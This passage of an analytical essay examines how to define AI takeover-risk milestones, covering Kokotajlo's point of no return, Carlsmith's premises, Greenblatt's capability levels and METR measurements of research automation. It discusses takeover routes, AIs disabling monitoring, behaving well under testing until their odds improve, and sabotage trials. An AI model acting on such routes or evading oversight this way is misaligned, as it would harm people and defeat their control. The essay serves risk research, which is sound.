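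Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* sets an even lower threshold. An unaligned AI would only have to neutralise its opponents, not command armies, because its position would then improve with time. At the time of writing, those opponents were "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. The AI might only need to convince the authorities that its safety training had worked, which plenty of respected people would already be saying. A company that dismissed the risk could get the same result by using an AI with no goals of its own to win the argument.

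### What the definition leaves open

"After the point of no return, it is too late to reduce the risk much" is a tautology. It is also nearly true by definition that the point comes no later than the takeover, because nobody can prevent what has already happened. (A takeover that people could later reverse would be an exception.)

The claim that the point of no return comes *years* before AIs gain control could be false. The gap depends on how long AIs would need to gain control and how long people would need to stop them. If AIs needed a decade, and governments could disconnect them in a week at almost any time during that decade, the point of no return would come right at the end and planners could safely ignore the gap. Useful evidence would include how long governments have taken to pass laws and agree on treaties about other dangerous technologies, and drills that measure how fast a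 company can shut down an AI that its customers depend on.

Kokotajlo has a separate argument for why the point might come before AI noticeably speeds up the economy. Faster growth and the loss of influence are both effects of AI abilities, and each follows after a delay. If $c$ is the date when the relevant abilities arrive and $d$ is the delay, the loss of influence comes first when

$$c_{\text{influence}} + d_{\text{influence}} < c_{\text{growth}} + d_{\text{growth}}.$$

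AI could bring about the point of no return with less ability than it needs to accelerate economic growth, and in less time. To automate ordinary jobs, an AI has to be cheaper than the workers, while a political faction might happily pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant strategist. Speeding up the world economy requires new products and factories, which take time to build, but Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to coincide, since both the abilities and the delays would have to match. This is a good argument that growth is an unreliable signal, but it doesn't establish which date comes first, and he accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates.

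Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth took off only around 1850. He thinks non-Westerners could do little by 1700 to change who would dominate the world.

He warns against relying on this analogy. Another reason for caution is that historians could argue indefinitely about whether 1700 was a point of no return, even with three centuries of hindsight. Nearly all of those empires had ended by 1980, so the answer depends on whether we mean political rule, culture or wealth.

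Another weakness of the claim that the point *can* come without superhuman AI is that no number of years without it happening would refute the claim. It becomes testable when someone specifies a mechanism and a probability. For the economic scenario, we could watch what happens when legislators try to restrict profitable AI. Kokotajlo's view would gain support if they kept failing as the industry grew, even where most voters wanted the restrictions, and lose support if they successfully restricted very profitable systems.

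Persuasion is the easiest of these to study. Experimenters can randomly assign people to talk with an AI or a skilled human campaigner, then measure how much their opinions change and whether the change lasts. Weak or brief effects would make the third scenario less likely. Strong effects would support only part of it, because the scenario also requires that governments become impossible to reach. Rival persuaders might also cancel out each other's effects.

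### A date for something gradual

A commenter under Kokotajlo's post agreed that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. The commenter imagined a one-kilogram ball falling to the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what someone will use to stop it. If a net can catch the ball only while its momentum is below $X$ kilogram-metres per second, the deadline is $X/9.8$ seconds after the drop, and a net twice as strong doubles that time. Because the deadline depends on the strength of the net, it would be odd to use the deadline to decide how strong a net to buy.

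The critic expected the loss of influence over AI to be far messier, with no single moment at which everything went wrong. In the critic's view, someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the chance of avoiding catastrophe had already gone. Some of it went when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks didn't discover natural selection. A historian could date a takeover because it is a physical event, but the date of the point of no return would depend on which alternative histories the historian considered.

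Kokotajlo had already allowed for some of this. The post says that influence might be lost gradually over several years and that the loss may have begun years ago, and the later essay says that the point "probably won't literally be a day". The critic complained that Kokotajlo mentioned gradual loss as an afterthought, when in reality the loss would be gradual and any date could only approximate it.

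Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to some "we", and that he measured the loss from the influence this group has now. It was therefore "false by definition" that most of the loss lay in the past. However much influence people had five years ago, the point of no return comes when they lose most of what little they have left.

This deals with the case of the ancient Greeks but creates another problem. If a group's influence halves every two years, and the point of no return means losing 80% of what the group has today, then that point is about 4.6 years away. In four years the group will have only a quarter of its present influence, but the point will still be 4.6 years away, so the group will never reach it. Measuring the loss from a fixed year would solve this problem. Someone choosing a career may prefer the moving version, since they can use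 it to judge how slow a plan can be before it loses most of its value. But they are then using the rate of loss, which they could state without mentioning a point of no return.

Another commenter defended the post by reading the date as a toy model. The commenter argued that people need some milestone before the final catastrophe to plan around, and that a rough one is better than assuming they will have full influence until the end. That seems fair. A date works quite well if a rival is about to release an unaligned AGI, but badly if an industry slowly gains political power.

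Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares scenarios with earlier and later arrivals of powerful AI by their leverage, meaning how much a given effort would achieve in each. More time before the critical period lets people gather resources and understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if that period is between two and ten years away. Planners can use this method, which has no cut-off, to allow for influence that grows before it shrinks.

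### Too late for whom, and with what means

The falling ball suggests a way to make the definition more exact. Suppose that a takeover would happen at time $T$, that an actor $A$ has a set of measures $M_A$ that would prevent it, and that each measure $m$ takes a time $L_m$ to work. Then

$$\text{point of no return for } A = T - \min_{m \in M_A} L_m.$$

If the takeover would come at the start of 2045, a student whose research would take ten years to matter has until 2035. Campaigners who could get an effective law passed in five years have until 2040. A president who could have the data centres switched off within a month has until December 2044. These people could agree about everything the AI can do and still give dates almost ten years apart for when they lose their influence. Subtracting the time a measure takes from the date of the takeover is too simple, though, because measures can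 also stop working. Switching off data centres will achieve little once the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

The choice of which actions count can also make the concept useless. If any physically possible action counts, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always type out the code of a friendly AI, as one commenter under Kokotajlo's post noted. If only the actions that people will actually take count, the outcome was settled before anyone built a computer. A useful date has to be defined for a specific actor and a realistic list of things that actor might do.

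Political will is especially hard to put on that list. *AI timelines and points of no return* (October 2025) distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. At the soft point, people could in theory still turn the AI systems off, but too little geopolitical will is left to do it. The writer thinks the soft point is about as irrecoverable as the hard one and is likely to come first. The writer also thinks some chances have already gone, such as the chance that even one G20 country would prioritize banning superintelligence.

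A commenter objected that the will to govern could disappear and return repeatedly, so its absence today doesn't mark a point of no return. Xi Jinping could order a secret study of how to stop superintelligence, then demand international negotiations under threat of nuclear war. Mass unemployment could bring anti-AI parties to power in a democracy. The writer replied that the soft point meant something stronger than today's lack of interest: a state in which AI interests had captured everything and no independent will to govern remained. That definition justifies the term but makes the soft point much harder to establish, because someone would have to show that no election, coup or disaster could restore the will to govern.

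### Whether anyone would know

Someone could show that the point of no return has passed only by ruling out every measure that anyone still has, but a single success would show that it hasn't. A false alarm will therefore be discovered only if people keep trying, and believing the alarm gives them a reason to stop. The difficulty is worse in the persuasion scenario, because the tools have damaged the judgement of the people who have to decide whether it is too late.

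Even a complete account of the future doesn't settle when the point of no return occurs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a scenario with two endings that depend on how a company responds to a suspect AI called Agent-4. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* defined the point as the moment when even elites can no longer discover that an AI is misaligned or act on the discovery. In the worse ending, the commenter placed it where the company declares Agent-4 innocent. But if nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the commenter would have moved the point back to the decisions that let it go wrong undetected, such as using too little computing power for alignment checks.

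The milestone can't serve as an alarm, but people can still forecast it. If there is a 30% chance that it will come before a student graduates, the degree loses roughly 30% of its expected value for reducing AI risk, whether or not anyone notices when it happens. Kokotajlo also defends imprecise definitions in general. He would rather work hard to sharpen a definition that captures what people care about than adopt an easy one that doesn't.

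Kokotajlo applies this to the speed of AI progress, which other forecasters had measured by economic growth. He proposes looking at the period before the first potential point of no return and asking, for example, whether there are smaller failures to learn from, how alarmed people are, and how many projects are near the front. Observers can answer each of these questions at the time, but they can't tell whether they are in that period.

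### Later use of the idea

By September 2022 Kokotajlo was looking for a substitute, and he published a post titled *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR stands for "point of no return"). Other people still linked to the original into 2026, but his group's headline forecasts are now about what AI can do. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, a revision of the *AI 2027* forecasts put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. The revision gave no date for the destruction of humanity, and the group has since moved the other two dates much closer.

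Concern about how long people can still act has moved into policy. In 2026 Kokotajlo and co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a way to delay superintelligence. Lawfare interviewed him about the plan and why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. An estimate like that partly serves the same purpose as the old date, and it specifies who would act and what they would do.

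Influence can also increase. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that many companies and governments were already waking up to AI. He expects that "before the end" governments will see a rival country's intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, as a threat to their own existence. It is unclear whether that would lead them to stop the race or to join it. If they did try to stop it, governments could gain the power to act during the same years that independent researchers lost theirs.

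## The case for stating the prerequisite as capabilities

People can eventually find out whether a forecast about AI capabilities was right. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development (R&D) by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. His earlier estimate was around 15%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In January 2029, people will be able to check the forecast by looking at whether AI companies still need human researchers, without first deciding whether humanity has lost its influence over the future.

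That is the main attraction of defining a milestone by capabilities. Anyone who does this has to defend separately the claim that links those capabilities to catastrophe. This makes the threat model longer and easier to attack, but critics can see which step to attack.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

One of the most careful attempts to do this is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from six premises, and the one that introduces the AI says that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems with three properties:

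- *Advanced capability.* The system beats the best people at certain kinds of work that, done well enough, "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* The system makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it chose the text in order to further an objective.
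- *Strategic awareness.* The system's model of the world is good enough to show it what gaining or keeping power would lead to. It could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person could. The Go program AlphaGo fails this condition because it models only the board.

The remaining premises are about what happens next. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build such systems. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems will seek power and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

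The definition doesn't settle who would win, so Carlsmith has to estimate separately the probability that damage would grow into disempowerment. Carlsmith thought there was about a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible before 2070, but only about a 5% chance that all six premises would hold, which he raised to over 10% a year later. The original estimates imply a joint probability of about 8% for the other five premises, so most of the doubt was about what the systems would do and whether people could stop them. If Carlsmith had started from "AI able to disempower humanity", the first estimate would have included some of that doubt, and readers would have had trouble separating it from doubts about technical progress.

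Carlsmith saw this problem. In a footnote, he considers defining the milestone as AI that transforms the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but rejects this definition because such a transformation is "the result, not the cause".

Even so, the advanced-capability condition is still partly defined by the outcome. Its tasks must "grant significant power", so applying it requires knowing something about power as well as about AI. This takes much less knowledge than predicting who would win a war with AI, because we can already see which skills give people power. A superhuman Go player doesn't meet the condition, for example, because skill at Go doesn't give people significant power. But reasonable people could disagree about persuasion, since some very persuasive people have run countries and others have had little power.

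The phrase "in today's world" also ties the definition to the conditions of 2021, which have already changed. Carlsmith acknowledges that the power a skill brings can shift dramatically as society and technology change. For instance, if software companies use AI to fix most of the flaws in their products, a hacking ability that would have brought great power in 2021 may bring very little in 2030. One solution is to list the tasks, delete the reference to power, and argue for the power separately. Carlsmith's own preferred threshold, that unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, comes close to this. Carlsmith didn't require it because weaker systems might also be dangerous.

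Replacing a condition with one that is easier to test can change its meaning, though. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to claims that have their own evidence. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Researchers can test that with a questionnaire. But an AI could pass the questionnaire without knowing what it would gain from controlling a power station.

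### Necessary and sufficient capabilities

Carlsmith had not heard of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. The three conditions are meant to be closer to necessary, so some systems that meet all three may not be very threatening.

The conclusions we can draw from a capability threshold depend on whether it is necessary or sufficient for a takeover, so a list that supports one conclusion may be useless for another. We can reassure people that today's AI can't take over by identifying a capability that a takeover requires and that today's AI lacks, but to warn them that next year's AI could, we need a list of capabilities that would be enough.

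When the evaluation group METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it treated the automation of AI research as one of two precursors to significant takeover risk, and concluded that further development would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held. This inference is sound only if a takeover requires one of those precursors. Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI is unimpressive at everything except persuasion would be an exception, if it is realistic. Reaching the threshold of fully automated AI research also wouldn't by itself show that a takeover is likely, because a precursor may not be enough to cause one.

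### When easy takeover is a premise

Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, reconstructs what Carlsmith sees as the classic argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. One premise of this version is that some AIs will be able to take over the world easily, with near-certain success and by many different routes.

The classic argument relies heavily on the premise that an AI would have many routes to power and would almost certainly succeed. On this premise, even if developers had given the AI a strong aversion to lying or killing, it would find a route that avoids whatever it counts as lying or killing. Hating to fail and be shut down wouldn't deter it either, because failure would be so unlikely. The premise therefore supports the conclusion that any AI with even a slight preference for the results of a takeover will choose one.

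It isn't obvious that most AIs would have even a slight preference for taking over the world. Carlsmith points out that someone might enjoy being handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want to rule the wasteland left after conquering it with nuclear weapons. A defender can reply that the AI will be powerful enough to take the kingdom intact. Someone else might want to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family, but conquering the world would take them away from home for a month. The defender can reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could conquer the world without giving up either.

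Each reply answers the objection by assuming a more powerful AI, which is less likely to exist, or at least likely to arrive later. A defender who doesn't adjust the probability of the premise to match is mixing two definitions, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

Without the premise, an AI's motives matter a lot. For example, an AI might want only for one paperclip to exist and already be 99.9% sure that it does. Taking over the world to check could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the attempt carries a 1% risk that people will destroy the paperclip, the AI should not try.

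Even an AI that could win a takeover may not want to attempt one. A commenter on the essay argued that an AI could sell its labour legally and buy a huge number of paperclips, without the losses of a war. As takeover gets easier, the gains from it relative to trade may also shrink.

Another commenter objected to calling easy takeover an assumption, since people who believe it have argued for it. That objection is fair in the case of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But if easy takeover is a conclusion, the argument for it needs a different starting point, and the obvious one is a description of what the AI can do.

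### Greenblatt's levels

Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* describes AI by how much it speeds up the people who build AI. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times faster, and a "10x AI" is as useful as having them work ten times faster.

Several conditions make the definition less open to interpretation. The company can spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and it has had a reasonable time to adopt the AI, such as six months. It is compared with a company that has only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023.

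Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would generally seem about as smart as a rather weak junior engineer at Google, but with vast knowledge, great speed and occasional stupidity. A 10x AI would seem as smart as a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. These impressions aren't part of the definition, and Greenblatt expected people to disagree radically about them.

Top-human-expert-dominating AI ranks above the 10x level. Its speed and cost conditions exclude a system that could do anything an expert can but would need a year and a billion dollars to do it. Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost half as much as a person, then noticed that an AI could fail this condition because of its own success in the labour market. Once AI outperforms experts, their wages should fall and the price of computing should rise until employers hardly care which they use.

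For a similar reason, the experts in the comparison may use only AI from before 2023. Otherwise, an expert could hand every question to the AI being tested and always match it, so the test would compare the AI with itself.

Greenblatt uses labour acceleration rather than the overall speed of AI progress in order to describe capability mostly independently of outside factors. If two companies have the same AI and one has ten times as many chips for experiments, that company will probably make faster progress, though its AI is no more capable of deceiving a supervisor. Someone who wants to know whether a safety measure would work on an AI of that ability therefore needs a description that doesn't depend on the number of chips. Greenblatt admits that labour acceleration doesn't exclude every outside factor, but it excludes many.

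### From faster labour to faster progress

To estimate how much a given level would speed up AI progress as a whole, the outside factors have to come back in. Greenblatt assumes that two fifths of progress comes from better software and three fifths from other sources, mainly more computing power. If $L$ is the labour multiplier and $t$ is the share of the extra speed that the company loses because computing power is scarce, then

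$$\text{overall progress} = \tfrac{2}{5}\big((L-1)(1-t)+1\big)+\tfrac{3}{5}.$$

A 3x AI gives the staff the equivalent of two extra copies of themselves, so $L-1$ is 2. If they lose a quarter of this gain waiting for experiments to run, 1.5 is left, and software improves 2.5 times as fast as before. Two fifths of 2.5 is 1, and adding the unchanged three fifths makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast. For a 10x AI with half the gain lost, software improves 5.5 times as fast and overall progress is 2.8 times as fast.

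| Labour multiplier | Nothing lost | A quarter lost | Half lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Greenblatt's best guess for a 10x AI is 3.2, which implies a loss of about 39%. The loss is larger than for a 3x AI because scarce computing power holds researchers back more as they speed up. Greenblatt compares this to tax brackets, in which each additional gain can be taxed at a higher rate than the one before.

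Greenblatt also calls it reasonable to start by taking the square root of the labour multiplier. A 10x AI would then make software improve about 3.2 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 1.9 times as fast. So two people could agree that a company has a 10x AI while one expects its overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast and the other expects 4.6 times. This is quite a good argument for Greenblatt's choice, because the two would disagree about the AI's level if they defined it by overall progress.

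### Whether some AI already qualified

The hardest objection to the levels came from a commenter who asked whether existing models had already passed them. AI companies use older AIs to generate training data for reasoning models and to grade those models' answers. Without the older AIs, a company might be unable to build an equally good reasoning model even if its employees thought twice as fast. By the definition, an unremarkable model such as GPT-4.1 might therefore already have more than doubled the company's labour, although it wasn't nearly that useful to the people who worked with it.

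Greenblatt replied that the definition was meant to cover only work that employees do or would typically do, and conceded that this made it less precise. An alternative was to count only research engineering, where experimenters could compare people working with and without AI. The commenter then pointed out the opposite danger, that an AI mediocre at engineers' usual tasks could be so good at mass-producing training environments that it set off an intelligence explosion without reaching the milestone.

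Another suggestion in the thread was to count an AI if it doubled the labour that people would otherwise do *or* if progress became more than 1.5 times as fast, perhaps for any reason. The strange AI would meet this test, but so would a company that had simply bought a lot of chips, which Greenblatt had tried to exclude.

None of this makes the levels circular, because nobody in the exchange had to consider whether AI would take over the world. But the definition is vague near the boundary, which matters more for a 2x AI than for a 10x AI, so a forecaster who uses the levels should state which work counts before the results come in.

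### Measuring research automation in 2026

In 2026 these questions became practical, because AI companies and evaluators began to publish measurements. Anthropic's programmers, for example, were producing on average about eight times as much code as before. That doesn't make a researcher eight times as productive, since coding is only part of the job. A July note by METR (2026) converts one figure into the other with a standard economic model:

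$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

Here $U$ is the gain in a researcher's overall productivity, $M$ is the rise in code output, $g$ is how much AI raises code output per hour of coding, and $\beta$ is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. $\sigma$, whose value is unknown, measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking of experiments.

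The value of $\sigma$ hardly matters when code output has risen eightfold. If coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, the productivity gain is 2.0 when $\sigma$ is 1 or 2, and about 1.9 when it is 0.5. This is because 8 happens to be close to $e^2$, or about 7.4, where small changes in $\sigma$ around 1 have no effect on the answer. The result still assumes that the additional code is as useful as the old code.

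METR (2026) also tried to measure how much AI agents working on their own contribute to better algorithms. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated their "expenditure horizon", its dollar measure of their contribution, at between $0 and $3,000. That is low, since $3,000 of human labour would buy an improvement of little more than 1%.

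A much larger investigation by METR found a larger effect in November. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the yearly gain of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark score had risen from about 15 points to about 29. METR's central estimate was that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other assumptions about question difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. It also judged that changes in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version omits the evidence for this.

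Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, where the added 0.7 is roughly 80% of an extra speed of 0.9. We can work backwards from 1.7 using Greenblatt's formula. If the company loses a quarter of its labour gain to scarce computing power, the labour multiplier is about 3.3, so Anthropic would have slightly better than 3x AI. The multiplier is 2.75 if it loses nothing and 4.5 if it loses half. The comparison is rough because METR measured benchmark scores against a baseline from 2024 and 2025, and software's share of progress may no longer be two fifths.

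People still disagree about what METR's findings show, but the disagreement is fairly narrow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, whereas Anthropic had said it might do so imminently. They disagree about how fast AI research is moving and why, and more data would help.

The findings also changed forecasts quickly. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

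A company may never face that choice, so this milestone is partly hypothetical, like "would succeed if it tried". But researchers can come much closer to measuring this one, by using a survey. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

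Direct measures of success can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. But researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise may not come entirely from better AI. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

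Someone could make AI research look nearly automated, or far from it, by choosing which single metric to cite. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics to use in combination, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval. They warn that benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

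### One sentence rewritten as five claims

Consider the sentence "AI able to disempower humanity will disempower it." The word "able" assumes success, and the sentence gives no date, no abilities and no obstacles. A writer who wanted to make it testable could replace it with five claims. The details here are only examples:

1. *Capability.* By the end of 2029, AI will outperform the best human experts at every item on a published list of tasks, including designing experiments, breaking into computers and negotiating.
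2. *Deployment.* By the end of 2030, a company will run a million copies of this AI at once and let them change its software and spend its money without human approval.
3. *Aims.* Within two years of that, many of the copies will try to take control of governments, armies and power grids, in pursuit of aims that the company did not intend.
4. *Success.* If they try, they will have a 40% chance of winning against specified defences: the company's monitoring, rival companies' AIs, and a government that can shut down data centres within a day.
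5. *Permanence.* If they win, people will not regain control within 50 years.

Each claim assumes that the ones above it are true. If their probabilities are 75%, 80%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the chance that all five are true is 3.6%. Multiplying the figures for capability and deployment gives the 60% for "built" in the earlier illustration, and the figures for aims and success are unchanged. The result is half the earlier 7.2% because people recover from half of the takeovers.

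Multiplying these probabilities can mislead a reader who forgets that each one depends on the earlier claims. An AI with every capability on the list would probably be better than today's AI at defeating the defences, so a reader who imagines today's AI will underestimate the chance of success. The product also covers only one route to disaster. An AI that was superb at persuasion and poor at everything else would not meet the capability claim but might still be dangerous, and estimating that risk would take a separate set of five claims.

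Evidence against the capability claim would be easy to recognise, because the claim is false if human experts still outperform AI on any of the listed tasks at the end of 2029. The list has to include realistic work, because benchmarks tend to leave out unclear goals and long projects. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing AI working alone with teams of people and with mixed teams of people and AI, which would be expensive but more informative.

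**The deployment claim** would be false if companies ran far fewer copies or kept requiring human approval for important actions. Companies already have much of the information needed to check this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A list of the actions that AI may take without approval would show what access it has. If companies won't publish such lists, they could give them to governments in confidence.

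Evidence against the aims claim is harder to find. Years of wide deployment with few attempts at sabotage would count against it, as would good results in tests for hidden misbehaviour. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and an AI that expects to lose may behave well until its chances improve. In a better test, researchers would secretly train unwanted goals into some models for auditors to find. If the auditors reliably found those goals and then found nothing similar in the deployed AI, believers in the claim should become less confident.

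The permanence claim would be less likely to be true if exercises showed that people could run power grids, hospitals and factories after disconnecting the AI, or if people kept weapons and communications that it couldn't reach. Except in the case of extinction, nobody could confirm the claim until 50 years after the takeover. It still belongs in the list, because a takeover that people reversed within a month might be a disaster without being a permanent loss of power.

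**The success claim is now the linking claim.** It connects the harm to an AI with stated abilities and access, and is no longer hidden in the word "able". One takeover attempt couldn't show that 40% was the wrong probability, but evidence about the steps could, because a takeover can't be more likely to succeed than any step it requires. Suppose the AI must disable the company's monitoring but succeeds in only 5 of 100 realistic trials when testers tell it to try. Then 40% is too high for that AI against that defence.

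Chan and colleagues propose this kind of trial, in which testers tell an AI to sabotage experiments or manipulate results and count how often the company's systems catch it. They note that the tests must run in closed environments, which makes them less realistic. Someone defending the success claim could also argue that the AI has another way around the monitoring. That reply would be legitimate if they said what the other way was, so that testers could try it next.

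## The case for defining danger by the AI and its surroundings together

The rewritten success claim specifies both what the AI can do and the defences it would face. Some researchers would include both in the definition of the milestone, because the same AI might be able to take over one world but not another. If so, we can't determine whether an AI is dangerous from its capabilities alone.

Greenblatt gave 80,000 Hours an example of surroundings that make takeover easier. The United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and both are pleased with their progress until the robots seize power by force. Before the arms race, an identical AI would have had no robot army to command.

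An AI's surroundings can also protect people. One participant in an online debate about takeover argued that robots and solar cells depend on human industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. An AI that wiped people out today would therefore lose its supplies. That protection will disappear if companies automate the mines, factories and power stations, even if the AI stays the same.

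Other AIs are part of the surroundings too. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an EA Forum essay that argues against AI doom, wrote that a rogue agent's chance of gaining control of the world depends mostly on its capabilities relative to those of other agents. An AI that could overpower everyone today might not be able to in a world where thousands of equally able AIs work for governments and companies.

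Which defences matter depends on how the AI would attack. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes two takeover scenarios that require different capabilities and unfold differently, because it is hard to judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage without knowing how the AI would try to take over. Better security at AI companies might stop an AI from escaping, for example, but it would do little against an AI that governments had already put in charge of their armies.

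We can write the chance that an attempt succeeds as $p(c, e)$, where $c$ is the AI's capabilities and $e$ is its environment. With a threshold of 25%, an AI is takeover-capable if $p(c, e) > 0.25$. Here are some invented values:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 5% | 1% |
| Middling AI | 40% | 10% |
| Strong AI | 90% | 60% |

A capability test is enough to classify the weak AI, which is below the threshold in both worlds, and the strong AI, which is above it in both. We need to know about the defences only to classify the middling AI. The argument for including the surroundings therefore matters more if many real systems are like the middling AI. Few would be if AIs could take over very easily by many paths, an assumption that *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* attributes to the classic arguments. If takeover is hard, AI might stay middling for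 years.

### Greenblatt's takeover-capable AI

The 25% threshold comes from Greenblatt's first definition of takeover-capable AI, which held part of the surroundings fixed by assuming that no other actor had access to powerful AI. The definition counted some indirect routes, in which the AI escaped and built a more powerful AI that it controlled, helped its developers seize power, or partnered with an adversary of the United States.

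A commenter worried that the definition depended too heavily on the assumption that nobody else will have powerful AI. Under that assumption, a leading AI company or a hostile government will have a huge advantage over the rest of the world as soon as it develops better systems. Its chance of taking over could plausibly exceed 25%, so the AI it started with might already count as dangerous.

Replacing the AI with something harmless shows the problem. Suppose China would have a 30% chance of taking over the world if it alone could ever build powerful AI. If Chinese engineers used a chess program along the way, the program would be part of a project that passes the threshold, even though it contributed nothing. The commenter saw a possible answer, that the AI of the time was only a tool and not agentic enough to "assist" or "partner" with anyone. This would exclude the chess program, but the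 argument is weaker now that companies use agents to carry out long projects.

The commenter suggested asking how much difference a specific failure would make, and proposed two tests:

- *Theft of the model.* Imagine two futures in which AI companies immediately get security good enough to protect all their later models. In one of them, thieves first take the current model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Stealing the model is catastrophic if the theft makes an AI-assisted takeover significantly more likely, for example at least twice as likely.
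- *Poor judgement about deployment.* In one future, companies immediately become good enough at judging the risk of power-seeking that they never deploy a model when doing so would do them more harm than good. In the other, they reach the same standard six months later. Uncontrolled, power-seeking AI is catastrophic if the delay makes takeover significantly more likely.

The details are meant to isolate the effect of current AI. If thieves were likely to steal later models anyway, losing today's model would seem to make little difference. If only one of the futures had permanent security, the comparison would mostly measure the benefit of protecting later models. The commenter imagined better judgement rather than better alignment because companies may have to choose between deploying misaligned AI and losing to competitors, and assuming that they could align their AI would leave that problem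 out.

The chess program fails both tests, as it should, because neither stealing it nor deploying it carelessly would change anything. But a ratio can give strange results. A theft that raises the risk of takeover from 1% to 2% counts as catastrophic, while one that raises it from 40% to 50% does not, though it adds ten times as much risk. A threshold in percentage points would avoid this. The deployment test has a different weakness. Companies may release several new models in six months, so the result describes a period of AI development rather than a particular system.

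Greenblatt agreed that the original definition was problematic and made the situation hard to reason about, but had deliberately rejected ideas like these because they seemed even harder to reason about. The commenter then suggested a simpler fix, which required the AI itself to have a better than 25% chance of ending up in power. The AI could have help from people, including people who mistakenly believed it was helping them. This definition would clearly have excluded the AI of the time. It would also have excluded a coup in which a company's leaders used the AI and kept the power for themselves, and the commenter doubted that Greenblatt wanted to exclude such coups.

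Greenblatt answered with a new definition, under which an AI is takeover-capable if "plausible interventions on known human controlled institutions within a few months" would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. This means that either the AI can take over by itself, or a group of people can use it to take over almost immediately and then resist any intervention. An AI running out of control inside OpenAI wouldn't qualify if outsiders could defeat it by forcing OpenAI to improve its security substantially. The same AI might qualify at a company that outsiders couldn't influence.

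### How much delay is enough

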